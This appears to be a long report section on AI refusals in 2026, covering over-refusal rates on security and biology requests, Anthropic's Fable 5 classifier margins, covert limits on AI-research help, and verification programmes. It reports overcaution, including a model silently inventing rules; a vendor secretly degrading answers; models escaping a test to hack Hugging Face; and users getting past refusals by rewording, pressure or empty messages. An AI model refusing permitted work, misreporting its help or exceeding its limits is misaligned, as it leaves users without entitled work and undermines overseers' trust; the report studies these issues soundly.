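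Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 both refused all the proofs of concept, but Astra refused only five explanations, while Opus 5.5 refused about half. The researchers counted fallbacks to the older Opus 5 as refusals, and these made up nearly all of Opus 5.5's refusals, so an ordinary user might have received a weaker answer instead of none. The three open-weight models almost never refused and completed about 60% of the risky requests that the researchers could check.

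Refusing every proof of concept hurts defenders. In InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, the chief scientist of the security firm NCC Group explains that it is almost impossible to confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it.

Saebo and colleagues also tested whether context helps, using 50 of the tasks and five of the models. When the user claimed to be working on a lab assignment, the share of safe requests that Opus 5.5 answered fell from 53.4% to 37.0%, or 12 fewer out of 73. It fell by less when the user claimed to be a security engineer or to be testing a client's systems. The lab assignment claim did not change how many safe requests the older GPT-5.6 Terra answered, but it reduced that model's refusals of risky requests from 54.5% to 20.8%. The other three models barely reacted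 to any explanation. A student who learned from one model how much to explain could therefore get the opposite result from another.

In the main test, 99.5% of the closed models' refusals came from the companies' filters, including fallbacks, rather than the models, so users could not argue back as they could with the models of 2024.

### How often trying again works

There is little data on how often people retry after a refusal, and even less on how often they succeed. The competition study recorded only one reply per conversation, so it can't show whether a refused student got the answer on a second attempt.

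Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used public chat logs from models in use between 2023 and 2025 to compare near-identical prompts that the same model had sometimes refused and sometimes answered. The analysis included only prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise enough estimates, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

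Of the non-empty messages users sent after a refusal, 58% repeated or reworded the request, and another 20% tried to trick or pressure the model. These users were not necessarily legitimate, so the figures can't replace the assumption in the earlier break-even example that 20% of legitimate users give up.

With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages sent after a refusal were empty. In a spot check, the model often responded to an empty message by producing what it had just refused to write, though Kireyev did not measure how often this happened. Getting an answer this way does not depend on having a good reason to ask. Security professionals quoted by InternetUA report similar inconsistency in current models, which may answer a request fully one day and refuse it the next.

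### When a program meets the refusal

An AI agent carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision, so a refusal may reach a program instead of a person. Campbell and colleagues did not test any agents, but they argue that refusals will cause more problems for agents than for students, because a student can reword a question or do the work by hand, whereas an agent might fail silently and leave a system exposed. Developers also often begin an agent's instructions by stating its role, such as a security agent with authority to analyse threats, and this is the kind of statement that seemed to backfire for the students.

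Small refusal rates add up over a long task. If an agent needs ten answers and each has an independent 12.2% chance of refusal, it gets all ten only 27% of the time ($0.878^{10}$). If rewording overcame half of the refusals, the agent would get all ten 53% of the time. Real refusals are probably not independent, since a task that triggers one is likely to trigger more.

A refusal may give an agent very little information. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports that 266 of 305 refusals on one set of medical questions consisted of a refusal code and no text. A refusal can also come late. In the tests by Saebo and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra's refusals were almost all immediate, but Claude Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (short pieces of text) before each refusal. A customer billed by the token would pay for that processing.

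Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MobileCybench*, give a better idea of what agents do after a refusal. They asked agents to find and exploit weaknesses in Android apps, which is closer to attack than most defensive work. Opus 4.8 met refusals in 25.0% of its runs and Opus 5 in 42.4%, even though Anthropic had verified the researchers for cyber work. In 51 of the 66 affected runs, nothing happened after the refusal. In 11, the agent still produced a successful exploit, either because it had saved one earlier or because it carried on.

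Agents don't feel accused, so the psychological cost disappears unless a person later has to deal with the failure. The learning and compliance costs move to whoever runs the agent, who has to notice the refusals and write code that rewords requests or sends them to another model. TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026) reports that security companies are already adopting several models for this reason. A small organisation without programmers may learn of a refusal only when it finds the work undone.

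### Refusals during a real attack

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco, published an essay about what it called the "safety penalty". Talos argued that each refusal sends an analyst back to working by hand, and that analysts have no time to spare during an attack. Cisco sells security products, and Talos used the essay to argue that organisations should control their own AI models. Talos gave no refusal rates but advised readers to start measuring theirs.

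Its one detailed case is an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into the company's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says its staff wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. The log was full of real attack commands, and the commercial models they tried first blocked the requests. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on the company's own computers.

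Cisco Talos says the switch delayed the response. Hugging Face doesn't mention a delay, and says AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. It also sees an advantage in keeping stolen passwords and attack data on its own computers, and says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

Cisco Talos and Campbell and colleagues both claim that attackers face no comparable friction, but neither measured it, and some criminals in OpenAI's threat reports did meet refusals. The attack on Hugging Face is also an unusual example, because OpenAI had removed the model's safeguards for the test. Attackers may also be able to use refusals against defenders. The technology services company WWT says in a blog post, *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, that some malware now contains text designed to make an AI model refuse to analyse it.

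## Claude Fable 5: a model released with deliberately wide blocking

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that the model's filters would block many harmless requests and gave its reasons. It loosened the filters in stages over the following months. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, but outside testers also measured how much the filters blocked.

### From Opus 4.7 to Fable 5

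Users complained about Opus 4.7 on Cursor's forum two months before Fable 5's launch. One user reported in *Claude opus 4.7* (2026) that the filter blocked even a request to change a setting from true to false, and that the same prompt failed more and more often when repeated. A reply in another thread, *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, acknowledged many false positives on legitimate code and suggested switching models. According to SC Media, users also complained about blocks on prompts in Russian, cybersecurity teaching material and computational work on the structure of biological molecules.

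With Fable 5, Anthropic made the switch to a different model automatic. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of security organisations. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that classifiers would screen Fable 5's traffic for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). If they flagged a request, the older Opus 4.8 would answer it and the user would see a notice. Anthropic argued that this was far better for the user than an outright refusal. The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, and Anthropic conceded that they were "stricter than would be ideal".

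The blocking was widest in biology. Anthropic's earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons, but Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic said it made the change because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, they were better than specialist models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapists use such viruses to deliver treatments, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

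Security professionals noticed the filters within hours. SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* reports that Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a team of offensive security researchers at IBM, found that Fable 5 rejected even a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche, another security specialist, said that asking it to "write secure code" set off the safeguards.

### How a safety margin works

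Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to behave like this on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) contains its explanation of the safety margin, and in a follow-up post Anthropic sorted security work into four groups:

- Prohibited uses, such as building ransomware, give attackers much more than they give defenders.
- High-risk dual-use work includes penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a system with its owner's permission. Only the permission distinguishes it from a real attack.
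- Low-risk dual-use work, such as listing the services that a public website runs, tends to help defenders more.
- Benign work includes debugging, secure coding, log analysis and responding to an attack.

Anthropic wanted to block the first two groups. A classifier boundary exactly at the edge of the second group would have let through every dangerous request scored slightly too low, so Anthropic moved the boundary further down, into the low-risk and benign groups. The safety margin is the band of requests between these two positions, and Anthropic made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

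The size of the margin depends on how far classifier errors and users' disguises can lower a dangerous request's score. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, and that a perfect classifier would give every dangerous request at least 60. The real one can score a request up to 15 points too low, and a user who disguises a request can lower its score by another 20. A dangerous request could then score only 25, so Anthropic would have to block everything that scores 25 or more to be sure of catching it. Any harmless request that scores between 25 and 60 falls in the margin.

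A block inside the margin is a mistaken refusal, but the classifier is working as Anthropic intended. Suiche's request for secure code belongs to Anthropic's benign group, as does the work Hugging Face's staff were doing in July, when commercial models refused to analyse the log of a real attack.

A developer can reduce the number of blocks in three ways: it can accept more risk by raising the boundary without changing anything else, decide that a task is no longer dangerous enough to block, or improve the classifier. If retraining cuts the error in the example from 15 points to 5 and the effect of a disguise from 20 points to 10, no dangerous request can score below 45, so the developer can raise the boundary to 45 without letting more dangerous requests through. Retraining may also lower the scores of harmless requests. A question about a blood test that used to score 50 might now score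 10 and would pass even if the boundary had not moved.

### Why 5% of sessions can be nearly all of a biologist's work

On average, under 5% of sessions are blocked, but the burden depends on how those sessions are spread among users. In an invented example, 1,000 people, 30 of them biologists, each have 100 sessions.

| Users | Sessions | Share with a fallback | Sessions with a fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
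| 30 biologists | 3,000 | 95% | 2,850 |
| 970 others | 97,000 | 1% | 970 |
| All 1,000 | 100,000 | 3.8% | 3,820 |

The average is comfortably below 5%, yet the biologists hardly ever get an uninterrupted session with the model.

The overall share of sessions with a fallback also falls when the people most affected give up. If half of the biologists stop using Fable 5, the share drops from 3.8% to 2.4%, even though the filter hasn't changed. A company that tracks only this figure could mistake the loss of its worst-served customers for a better filter.

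Anthropic's 5% figure is the share of sessions in which the safeguards triggered, correctly or not, and most of the sessions in the total probably had nothing to do with security or biology. A security practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief UK misread it as the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocks, but the practitioner's complaint was still fair. In the practitioner's own tests, legitimate security prompts triggered the safeguards much more than 5% of the time, and routine terms such as CVE, the label for a publicly catalogued software flaw, often triggered them.

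### What independent tests found

Organisations that compare AI models had trouble testing Fable 5 because they couldn't always tell which model had answered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects their results from June. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks to another model on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly on science questions. Agents' Last Exam tests models on long computer tasks, and its evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them.

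Vals AI, another testing company, scored Fable 5 once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions that Fable 5 declined, and once with every declined question counted as a failure. Counting them as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lowered the score from 93.18% to 55.56% and moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. Vals AI also found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions on biology and cybersecurity. An overall score hides refusals concentrated in a few subjects, for the same reason that an average across all sessions does.

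The two GPQA scores differ by 37.62 percentage points, which is the share of questions that Fable 5 declined and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. The filters must therefore have blocked at least 37% of the test. A user with the fallback still got correct answers to 93% of the questions, and so lost very little to the block on questions of this kind.

The fallback was automatic in Anthropic's own apps, but developers who reached Fable 5 through its programming interface, or API, got an outright refusal unless they had switched the fallback on. For a company building a study aid for science students, the difference between 93% and 56% could have depended on whether a programmer had found the setting.

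A weaker model probably falls further behind a stronger one on long tasks than on exam questions. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone and 17.6% of those in which Opus 4.8 did some or all of the work. The diverted tasks don't seem to have been harder, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 24.0% on the whole test.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could also miss the switch. The tool recorded it in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model did the work. Anthropic counted this as a visible fallback, but the log entry reduces the learning cost only for users who see it.

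### The hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic had also built a restriction that users were not supposed to notice. It said that Fable 5 would give weaker help with developing frontier AI models, without notifying the user or providing a fallback. This disclosure was on page 13 of the model's 319-page system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests. *One AI Company’s ‘Overcaution’ Seems to Be Many Users’ ‘Sabotage’* (Pearl, 2026) quotes the methods, which included changing the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings.

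In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, the system card estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. These estimates imply a heavy burden on a few customers. If those organisations used Fable 5 about as much as the average customer, the limits would have weakened responses to roughly 30% of their requests. If they used it ten times as much, the share would be about 3%.

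People who usually disagree with each other objected immediately, and *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called it appalling to lose access to a leading model in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies exaggerate dangers to justify a monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own frontier research while holding back others who tried to do such research. Critics also feared that the limits would delay academic research, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

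Anthropic apologised within two days of the launch and said that it had made the wrong trade-off. It promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and that developers using the API would get a reason for each refusal. It then revised the system card to describe the new arrangement.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) includes Anthropic's explanation for originally making the safeguard invisible. People can probe a visible safeguard by changing a request until the notice stops appearing, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible safeguard doesn't give them that signal, so Anthropic could aim it more narrowly, with very few false positives, and release the model sooner. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the visible version, so the change may have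 led to more mistaken blocks for some people.

A hidden downgrade has a much higher learning cost than a visible fallback. Users who see a notice know at once that a weaker model answered, and can reword the question or take it elsewhere. If the downgrade is hidden, they first have to suspect it, and can then check only by giving the same task to other models and comparing the results. Until then they may rely on bad advice.

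People whom the limits never affected also have this doubt. Suppose that Fable 5 gives poor answers to 5% of difficult engineering questions without the hidden limits, and always gives one when they apply. If the limits affect 0.03% of requests, they cause about 0.6% of all the poor answers. At an organisation where they affect 30% of requests, they cause about 90%. Nearly everyone who suspects sabotage will be wrong, but the few who are right can't prove it, because users in both places see only an unconvincing answer and can't tell what caused it.

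### How the filters changed between July and November

On 12 June, the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards, though Anthropic said the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new security classifier, which Anthropic said would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The fix therefore burdened programmers, few of whom had anything to do with the original problem.

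For biology, by contrast, Anthropic loosened the blocking. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026), it admitted that it had launched Fable 5 with "almost all biology queries blocked" and announced that a new classifier had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Blocked requests now went to Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, so each remaining fallback was probably less of a burden on the user too.

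Anthropic's engineers had started with the classifier's constitution, the written rules for what it should block and allow. They rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in detail and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. They then produced new training examples based on the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. The old classifier had treated a question about lab results much like a question about growing a pathogen. The new one could tell them apart more often, which allowed Anthropic to move the boundary between blocked and allowed requests.

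The announcement doesn't give the share of harmful requests that either classifier missed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from accepting more risk. Anthropic's account suggests that most of the improvement came from telling harmful requests from harmless ones more accurately.

Patients, students and doctors gained most. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, and Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. An 85% cut in biology fallbacks can leave researchers with most of theirs. If 80 of every 100 fallbacks had come from everyday health and study questions and 20 from researchers, removing all 80 of the former and only 5 of the latter would be an 85% cut, but researchers would still have 15 of their 20.

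Some of this difficulty would remain even with better classifiers. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against, and that scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom. A request to do either kind of work could look the same whether it came from a drug company or from someone planning an attack. Retraining a classifier on the text of requests can't separate identical ones, so further progress here depends on knowing who is asking.

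Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, with changes mainly to security. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the security filters. One reason was that Fable 5.1 was now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write programs that exploit them. Requests for penetration testing or for scanning compiled programs (software without its readable source code) still went to Opus models. Fable 5.1 kept Fable 5's biology safeguards, according to Anthropic's system card.

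Anthropic describes the 60% reduction on the same page as both fewer interventions per session and fewer false positives, which need not be the same. In June, Anthropic had partly meant to block searching for vulnerabilities. Allowing it in September was a policy change that reduces interventions even if the classifier makes as many mistakes as before. The distinction doesn't matter to a defender who wants the vulnerability found.

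The Fable 5.1 announcement also gives a rough measure of how much the remaining safeguards lower performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The two are the same model with different safeguards, so the filters probably account for much of the five-point gap, though some of it could be chance.

Commercial pressure may have contributed to these changes. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) describes the interruptions as a major criticism from developers. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions.

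Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next versions on 9 November, at a lower price. Fable 5.2 kept strong security and biology safeguards, and Anthropic presented these as the condition for offering the model to everyone. Organisations in either field could apply for Mythos 5.2 through recently expanded verification programmes. These arrangements were still in place at the start of December 2026, when people asking everyday medical questions had regained most of what the June filters had blocked and security staff had regained part of it. Professional biologists still got a weaker model unless Anthropic had verified them.

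Anthropic changed its treatment of AI research again with Fable 5.2. Pearl reports that in late November, after a developer accused Claude of sabotaging machine-learning work, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company does not degrade answers about AI research when the model is in use. But during training, it had limited some of Fable 5.2's AI research skills to about the level of Opus 5.5. These included work on kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips run fast.

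This kind of limit applies equally to everyone, so no classifier has to identify suspicious users and nobody gets flagged by mistake. But users get no notice of it, and those who haven't read the spokesperson's reply may not know that another model would do better. The limit can also hurt people who aren't building AI models to compete with Anthropic. In the Fable 5.1 announcement, Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 had written kernels that made seven biology models run up to 2.5 times as fast, and noted that academic laboratories often can't afford such work.

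Pearl's other examples show how long the suspicion from June lasted. The founder of a dating company complained that Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' preferences about skin colour. Anthropic's spokesperson attributed some of the complaints to "overcaution", in which Claude sticks too closely to rules it made up during a long task, and denied that anyone had trained it to sabotage work. He also pointed out that some of the circulating screenshots came from the outdated system card. His explanation may well be right, but Anthropic will find it harder to convince people that a bad answer is an accident because it once planned to weaken answers secretly.

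### Whether the wide margin was worth it

Anthropic's main defence is that wide blocking let everyone else have the model sooner. Waiting for better filters would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The new biology classifier came 59 days after the launch, and the suspension took up 19 of those days, so other users gained about 40 days of access. A biologist who got an answer from Opus 4.8 during that time was hardly worse off than if Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, because Opus 4.8 would then have been the best Claude model available to them. Launching early also gave Anthropic real traffic to learn from. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, partly to find false positives.

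This is a good argument for a temporary block with a visible fallback. It is weaker for the classifier introduced in July, because the early release was supposed to benefit programmers, among others. It also weakens over time, because in June the alternative to blocking biologists was to make everyone wait, but by December Anthropic had had six months to find another solution.

The second defence is the risk of catastrophe. Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant help in developing a biological weapon, and the earlier break-even calculations showed that even a very small chance of disaster can outweigh many lost answers. The fallback strengthens this defence by reducing what each mistake costs the user. If losing an answer costs a user $5 but getting a weaker one costs only $1, the developer can justify blocking requests about a fifth as likely to be harmful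 as it could without the fallback.

Some evidence suggests that the safeguards make attacks harder. SC Media reports a test in which an automated attacker had 400 turns to complete mostly simple hacking tasks and could start again whenever it was blocked. It succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. The test doesn't show how much of the difference came from the wide margin, or how a more patient human attacker would do. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media that such protections are "speed bumps rather than barricades". Anthropic predicted in June that other companies could release comparable models with fewer protections within six to twelve months, which would mean the safeguards only delay attackers.

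The case for hiding a limit is much weaker. Anthropic was right that people can probe a visible safeguard, and its narrower hidden one would have interrupted fewer honest users. But it had disclosed the policy in the system card, so the rival AI companies it was worried about knew to look for the limit. They also had the staff and money to run the same task on several models and compare the results, which a doctoral student would have found much harder. A hidden limit therefore puts most of its learning cost on the people least able to bear it, and it may leave them with a worse answer than Opus 4.8 would have given openly.

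The limits on AI research also differ from the biology filters in who benefits from a mistake. Blocking a harmless biology question annoys a customer who may leave, so Anthropic has a reason to fix the filter. It has less reason to hurry when it blocks a harmless question about training AI models, because the person refused may work for a competitor. Its safety concerns may still be sincere, but outsiders have good reason to ask for more evidence before accepting this kind of block. Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that one misplaced element can badly damage an otherwise comprehensive safety policy. The hidden limits affected 0.03% of traffic, but they made it harder for Anthropic to defend the biology filters, for which it had a much better case.

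## Proving who you are to lift a restriction

Classifiers can't tell apart identical requests from different people, so a verification programme checks the person instead. Users prove who they are or what work they do, and the developer relaxes some of its filters for them. The students at the cyber defence competition could only say they had permission, which anyone can do, but a passport or a company registration number is harder to fake.

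The terms of these programmes changed a lot during 2026. In April, people applied to Anthropic's programme through a single form, *Cyber Use Case*. By December, that programme had three tiers and Anthropic had started a Life Sciences Verification Program. OpenAI had also turned its Trusted Access for Cyber into a two-tier scheme called Daybreak. The general public faces a related check in ChatGPT, where OpenAI guesses whether a user is under 18 and lets adults it has mistaken for minors prove their age.

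### Access for security work

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the help page for the first scheme, explains who could apply in early December and what they could apply for. OpenAI has a similar page for Daybreak.

| Tier | Who may apply | What it unlocks | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming that a flaw is real | Two days |
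| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive work on some models | None given |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, and access to specialised cyber models | None given |

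Defense Access requires an individual to have a paid plan, a physical photo ID and a phone for a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. It must confirm that its staff use multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password) and that it replaces its API keys, the codes that let programs use the model, at least every seven days. Red Team Access adds background checks on staff, devices that the organisation controls and evidence of expertise. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access.

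OpenAI asks more of individuals than Anthropic does. According to OpenAI, before they can start the identity check, they must be at least 18, pay for a plan, switch on a feature called Advanced Account Security and register a physical security key, a small device that proves who is signing in. OpenAI offers some users a discounted pair of keys. Advanced Account Security turns off passwords and email recovery, so someone who loses every key and recovery code may lose the account for good. The company Persona runs the identity check. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that it includes a government ID, the kind of identity checks that banks make, and signals such as the health of the user's device.

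These requirements are meant to limit misuse. Criminals spent three weeks attacking organisations with a stolen AI access key, and a key with relaxed filters would have been even more useful to them.

An individual who passes all of OpenAI's checks gets relatively little in return. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol have the same safeguards for Blue users as for everyone else. Individuals can't apply for Red. In June, OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* offered approved users more precise safeguards on GPT-5.5, the default model in its list. Independent researchers now have to do more to qualify, and they get reduced refusals only on models that are one or two behind the latest. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra to Blue.

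Approval also doesn't guarantee that the blocks will stop. In July, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* said that approval belonged to one organisation ID, so someone whose employer was approved could still be blocked in a personal workspace. By December, even one person's Claude account and Claude Console account (the one programmers use) counted as separate organisations. In larger organisations, an administrator must assign access before anyone can use it. OpenAI's app has a switch that is off by default. Someone refused after approval has to find out whether the cause is the switch, the account, the tier or a mistake by the filter, which brings back some of the learning cost.

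People who use Claude through another company's product, such as programmers on Cursor, also have to ask that company for a link to the application. In July, Anthropic said that not all such platforms took part.

### Access for biologists

Biologists had to wait longer. On 27 August, eleven weeks after Fable 5's launch, Anthropic said it was working with the US government on a programme to give life scientists access to its Mythos models. It had already enrolled the first participants. By November, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* listed the newest model as open to vetted organisations. Biologists can't use the security scheme to get access, because it changes only the cyber filters.

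OpenAI also relies on institutions. Its *Trusted access for biology research* asks for a verifiable affiliation and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission, to keep out people "without a legitimate scientific need". *Life Science Research Special Access Program* describes an earlier kind of access for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. It concedes that the standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers doing useful work.

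Requiring an institutional affiliation makes more sense in biology than in computing. A university laboratory has safety rules, locked freezers and colleagues who would notice something odd, while an honest researcher working alone may have none of these. OpenAI says it considers biosafety and security controls before granting access. But the rule also excludes people whose work never involves a pathogen, such as a retired biochemist who analyses public data at home.

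Cheap access also depends on affiliation. In August, Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions for scientists, but a principal investigator at an academic or nonprofit institution had to sign up first and could then add lab members, such as doctoral students. Any researcher could still apply for research credits, even without an institution.

### Two applicants, one form

Suppose two people need Defense Access to get Claude's help confirming that a software flaw is real. One works for a security firm. The other learned the subject at home and has no employer or publications.

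At the firm, one administrator applies for everybody, so the employee may never see the form. If the application takes six hours and 40 colleagues gain access, the firm has spent nine minutes per person.

The self-taught researcher does all of the work herself, and only she benefits. She has to discover that the programme exists, buy a plan, apply from the right account, and choose to verify as an individual rather than as a business. The identity check takes under five minutes, according to Anthropic's instructions as quoted in the forum thread *Claude may require identity verification in some cases*. She must then describe her security work without a job title to support the description.

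Anthropic's page doesn't list publications as a requirement for this tier, and it includes individual researchers among the intended users. She may well have access within two days. But Anthropic's advice on speeding up a review favours people with a public record. The company prefers links to registries and certification directories, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The name on the evidence must also match the applicant's. If she has found flaws under a pseudonym, as many security researchers do, she must either reveal that the pseudonym is hers or apply without that evidence.

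| Cost | Employee of a security firm | Self-taught researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Asking the administrator | Finding the programme, choosing the right account and route, guessing what will count as evidence |
| Compliance | Almost none once the firm has access | Paid plan, photo ID, selfie, a description of her work and perhaps proof of it |
| Psychological | Small, since the firm makes the application | Handing over a passport, and a personal rejection if it fails |

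By default, approval covers only internal work on a firm's own systems. Security firms mostly work on other people's systems, so the employee's firm needs a separate approval for each service it sells, which takes about another week. Bug bounty research, in which companies pay outsiders for finding flaws, counts as internal use if the researcher does it independently, so she could start immediately.

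The gap widens if both want to write a working exploit, which requires Red Team Access. An established testing firm needs one public proof of expertise, such as a recent credit for reporting a catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certifications, and a recent report, contract or client reference. The researcher would first have to start a company. She would then have to either earn a public credit in its name or find a qualified colleague and a client and wait a year.

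OpenAI's terms for organisations create another difference between large and small applicants. If somebody misuses the access and a third party claims damages, the organisation must cover OpenAI's costs, and OpenAI's addendum removes the usual limit on what the organisation might owe. A large firm can ask its lawyers and insurers about that clause, but the owner of a two-person firm may be risking the whole business by accepting it.

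The researcher lacks what public administration scholars call "administrative capital", which means knowing an institution's rules, procedures and habits well enough to get what one needs from it. Ayesha Masood and Muhammad Azfar Nisar introduced the term in a 2021 study of doctors in Pakistan applying for maternity leave. Even highly educated people can have little of it. The researcher may be a better hacker than the employee and still apply from the wrong account, and Anthropic doesn't let applicants edit or withdraw an application after sending it.

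Applicants can also draw on someone else's administrative capital. The employee relies on the administrator's, and a company can hire a consultant. Both are easier for people who already belong to an organisation, so a programme that depends on paperwork partly measures how well connected an applicant is, which is a poor substitute for measuring her honesty.

### Mistaken rejections and how to challenge them

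Like a classifier, a verification programme can make two kinds of mistake, approving an attacker or turning away someone who qualifies. In July, Anthropic wrote, "We expect to occasionally decline eligible applications incorrectly", and included an appeal form on the same page. Its page for the expanded programme has neither the admission nor the form. Anthropic instead tells rejected applicants that they can reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence.

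In an appeal, the company looks again at the evidence it has, while a new application makes the applicant do the work again. How much this difference matters depends on why the company made the mistake. If it turned away 10% of eligible people at random, a second attempt would leave only 1% without access. But if it turned someone away because she had no institution to vouch for her, her second application would fail for the same reason.

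Some of the reasons an application may fail are beyond the applicant's control. In October, Anthropic listed factors that might count against an organisation. These include work unrelated to defence, an identity Anthropic can't confirm, a legal environment in which someone could compel the organisation to share its access, and a customer base that is mainly military, intelligence or police. The last two concerns are reasonable for powerful hacking tools, but a company can't resolve them by sending better documents. A hospital's security team, for example, could be at a disadvantage because of its country's government.

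OpenAI's individual applicants have less recourse. OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a verification decision or give details about the checks behind it. The system offers some people another attempt. Daybreak also isn't available in every region.

In the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one user passed Persona's identity check but kept getting a message that either the check had failed or the account was ineligible. Support could not find out which. The same user had got into Anthropic's programme instantly. In another thread, *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, a certified bug bounty hunter, described a check that kept failing and restarting. Another user there had problems on Windows and Android, then registered without trouble on an Apple device. If the software was at fault, better evidence of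 honesty would not have helped.

A third user, in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, lost access a day after receiving a welcome email. OpenAI has acknowledged one error of this kind. It corrected a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual accounts affected, and apologised. This left much of the work of correcting OpenAI's mistake to those users, who had to reapply under the current requirements with no guarantee of regaining access.

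Complaints can't show how often verification goes wrong, and the companies' help pages don't give approval rates, actual waiting times or a breakdown of rejections by country or affiliation. The closest they come to a statistic is Anthropic's remark that Red Team reviews are taking longer than two weeks because of high demand.

An approval rate alone could mislead, because it leaves out people who would qualify but never apply. Suppose that 1,000 employees of firms and 1,000 independent researchers would qualify. If 900 of the employees apply and 90% succeed, 810 get access. If only 200 of the independents apply and 80% succeed, 160 do. The company could truthfully report approving 88% of applications, although only 16% of the independents had access, compared with 81% of the employees. The Social Security office closings similarly kept many people who would have qualified from applying.

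### Proving that you are an adult

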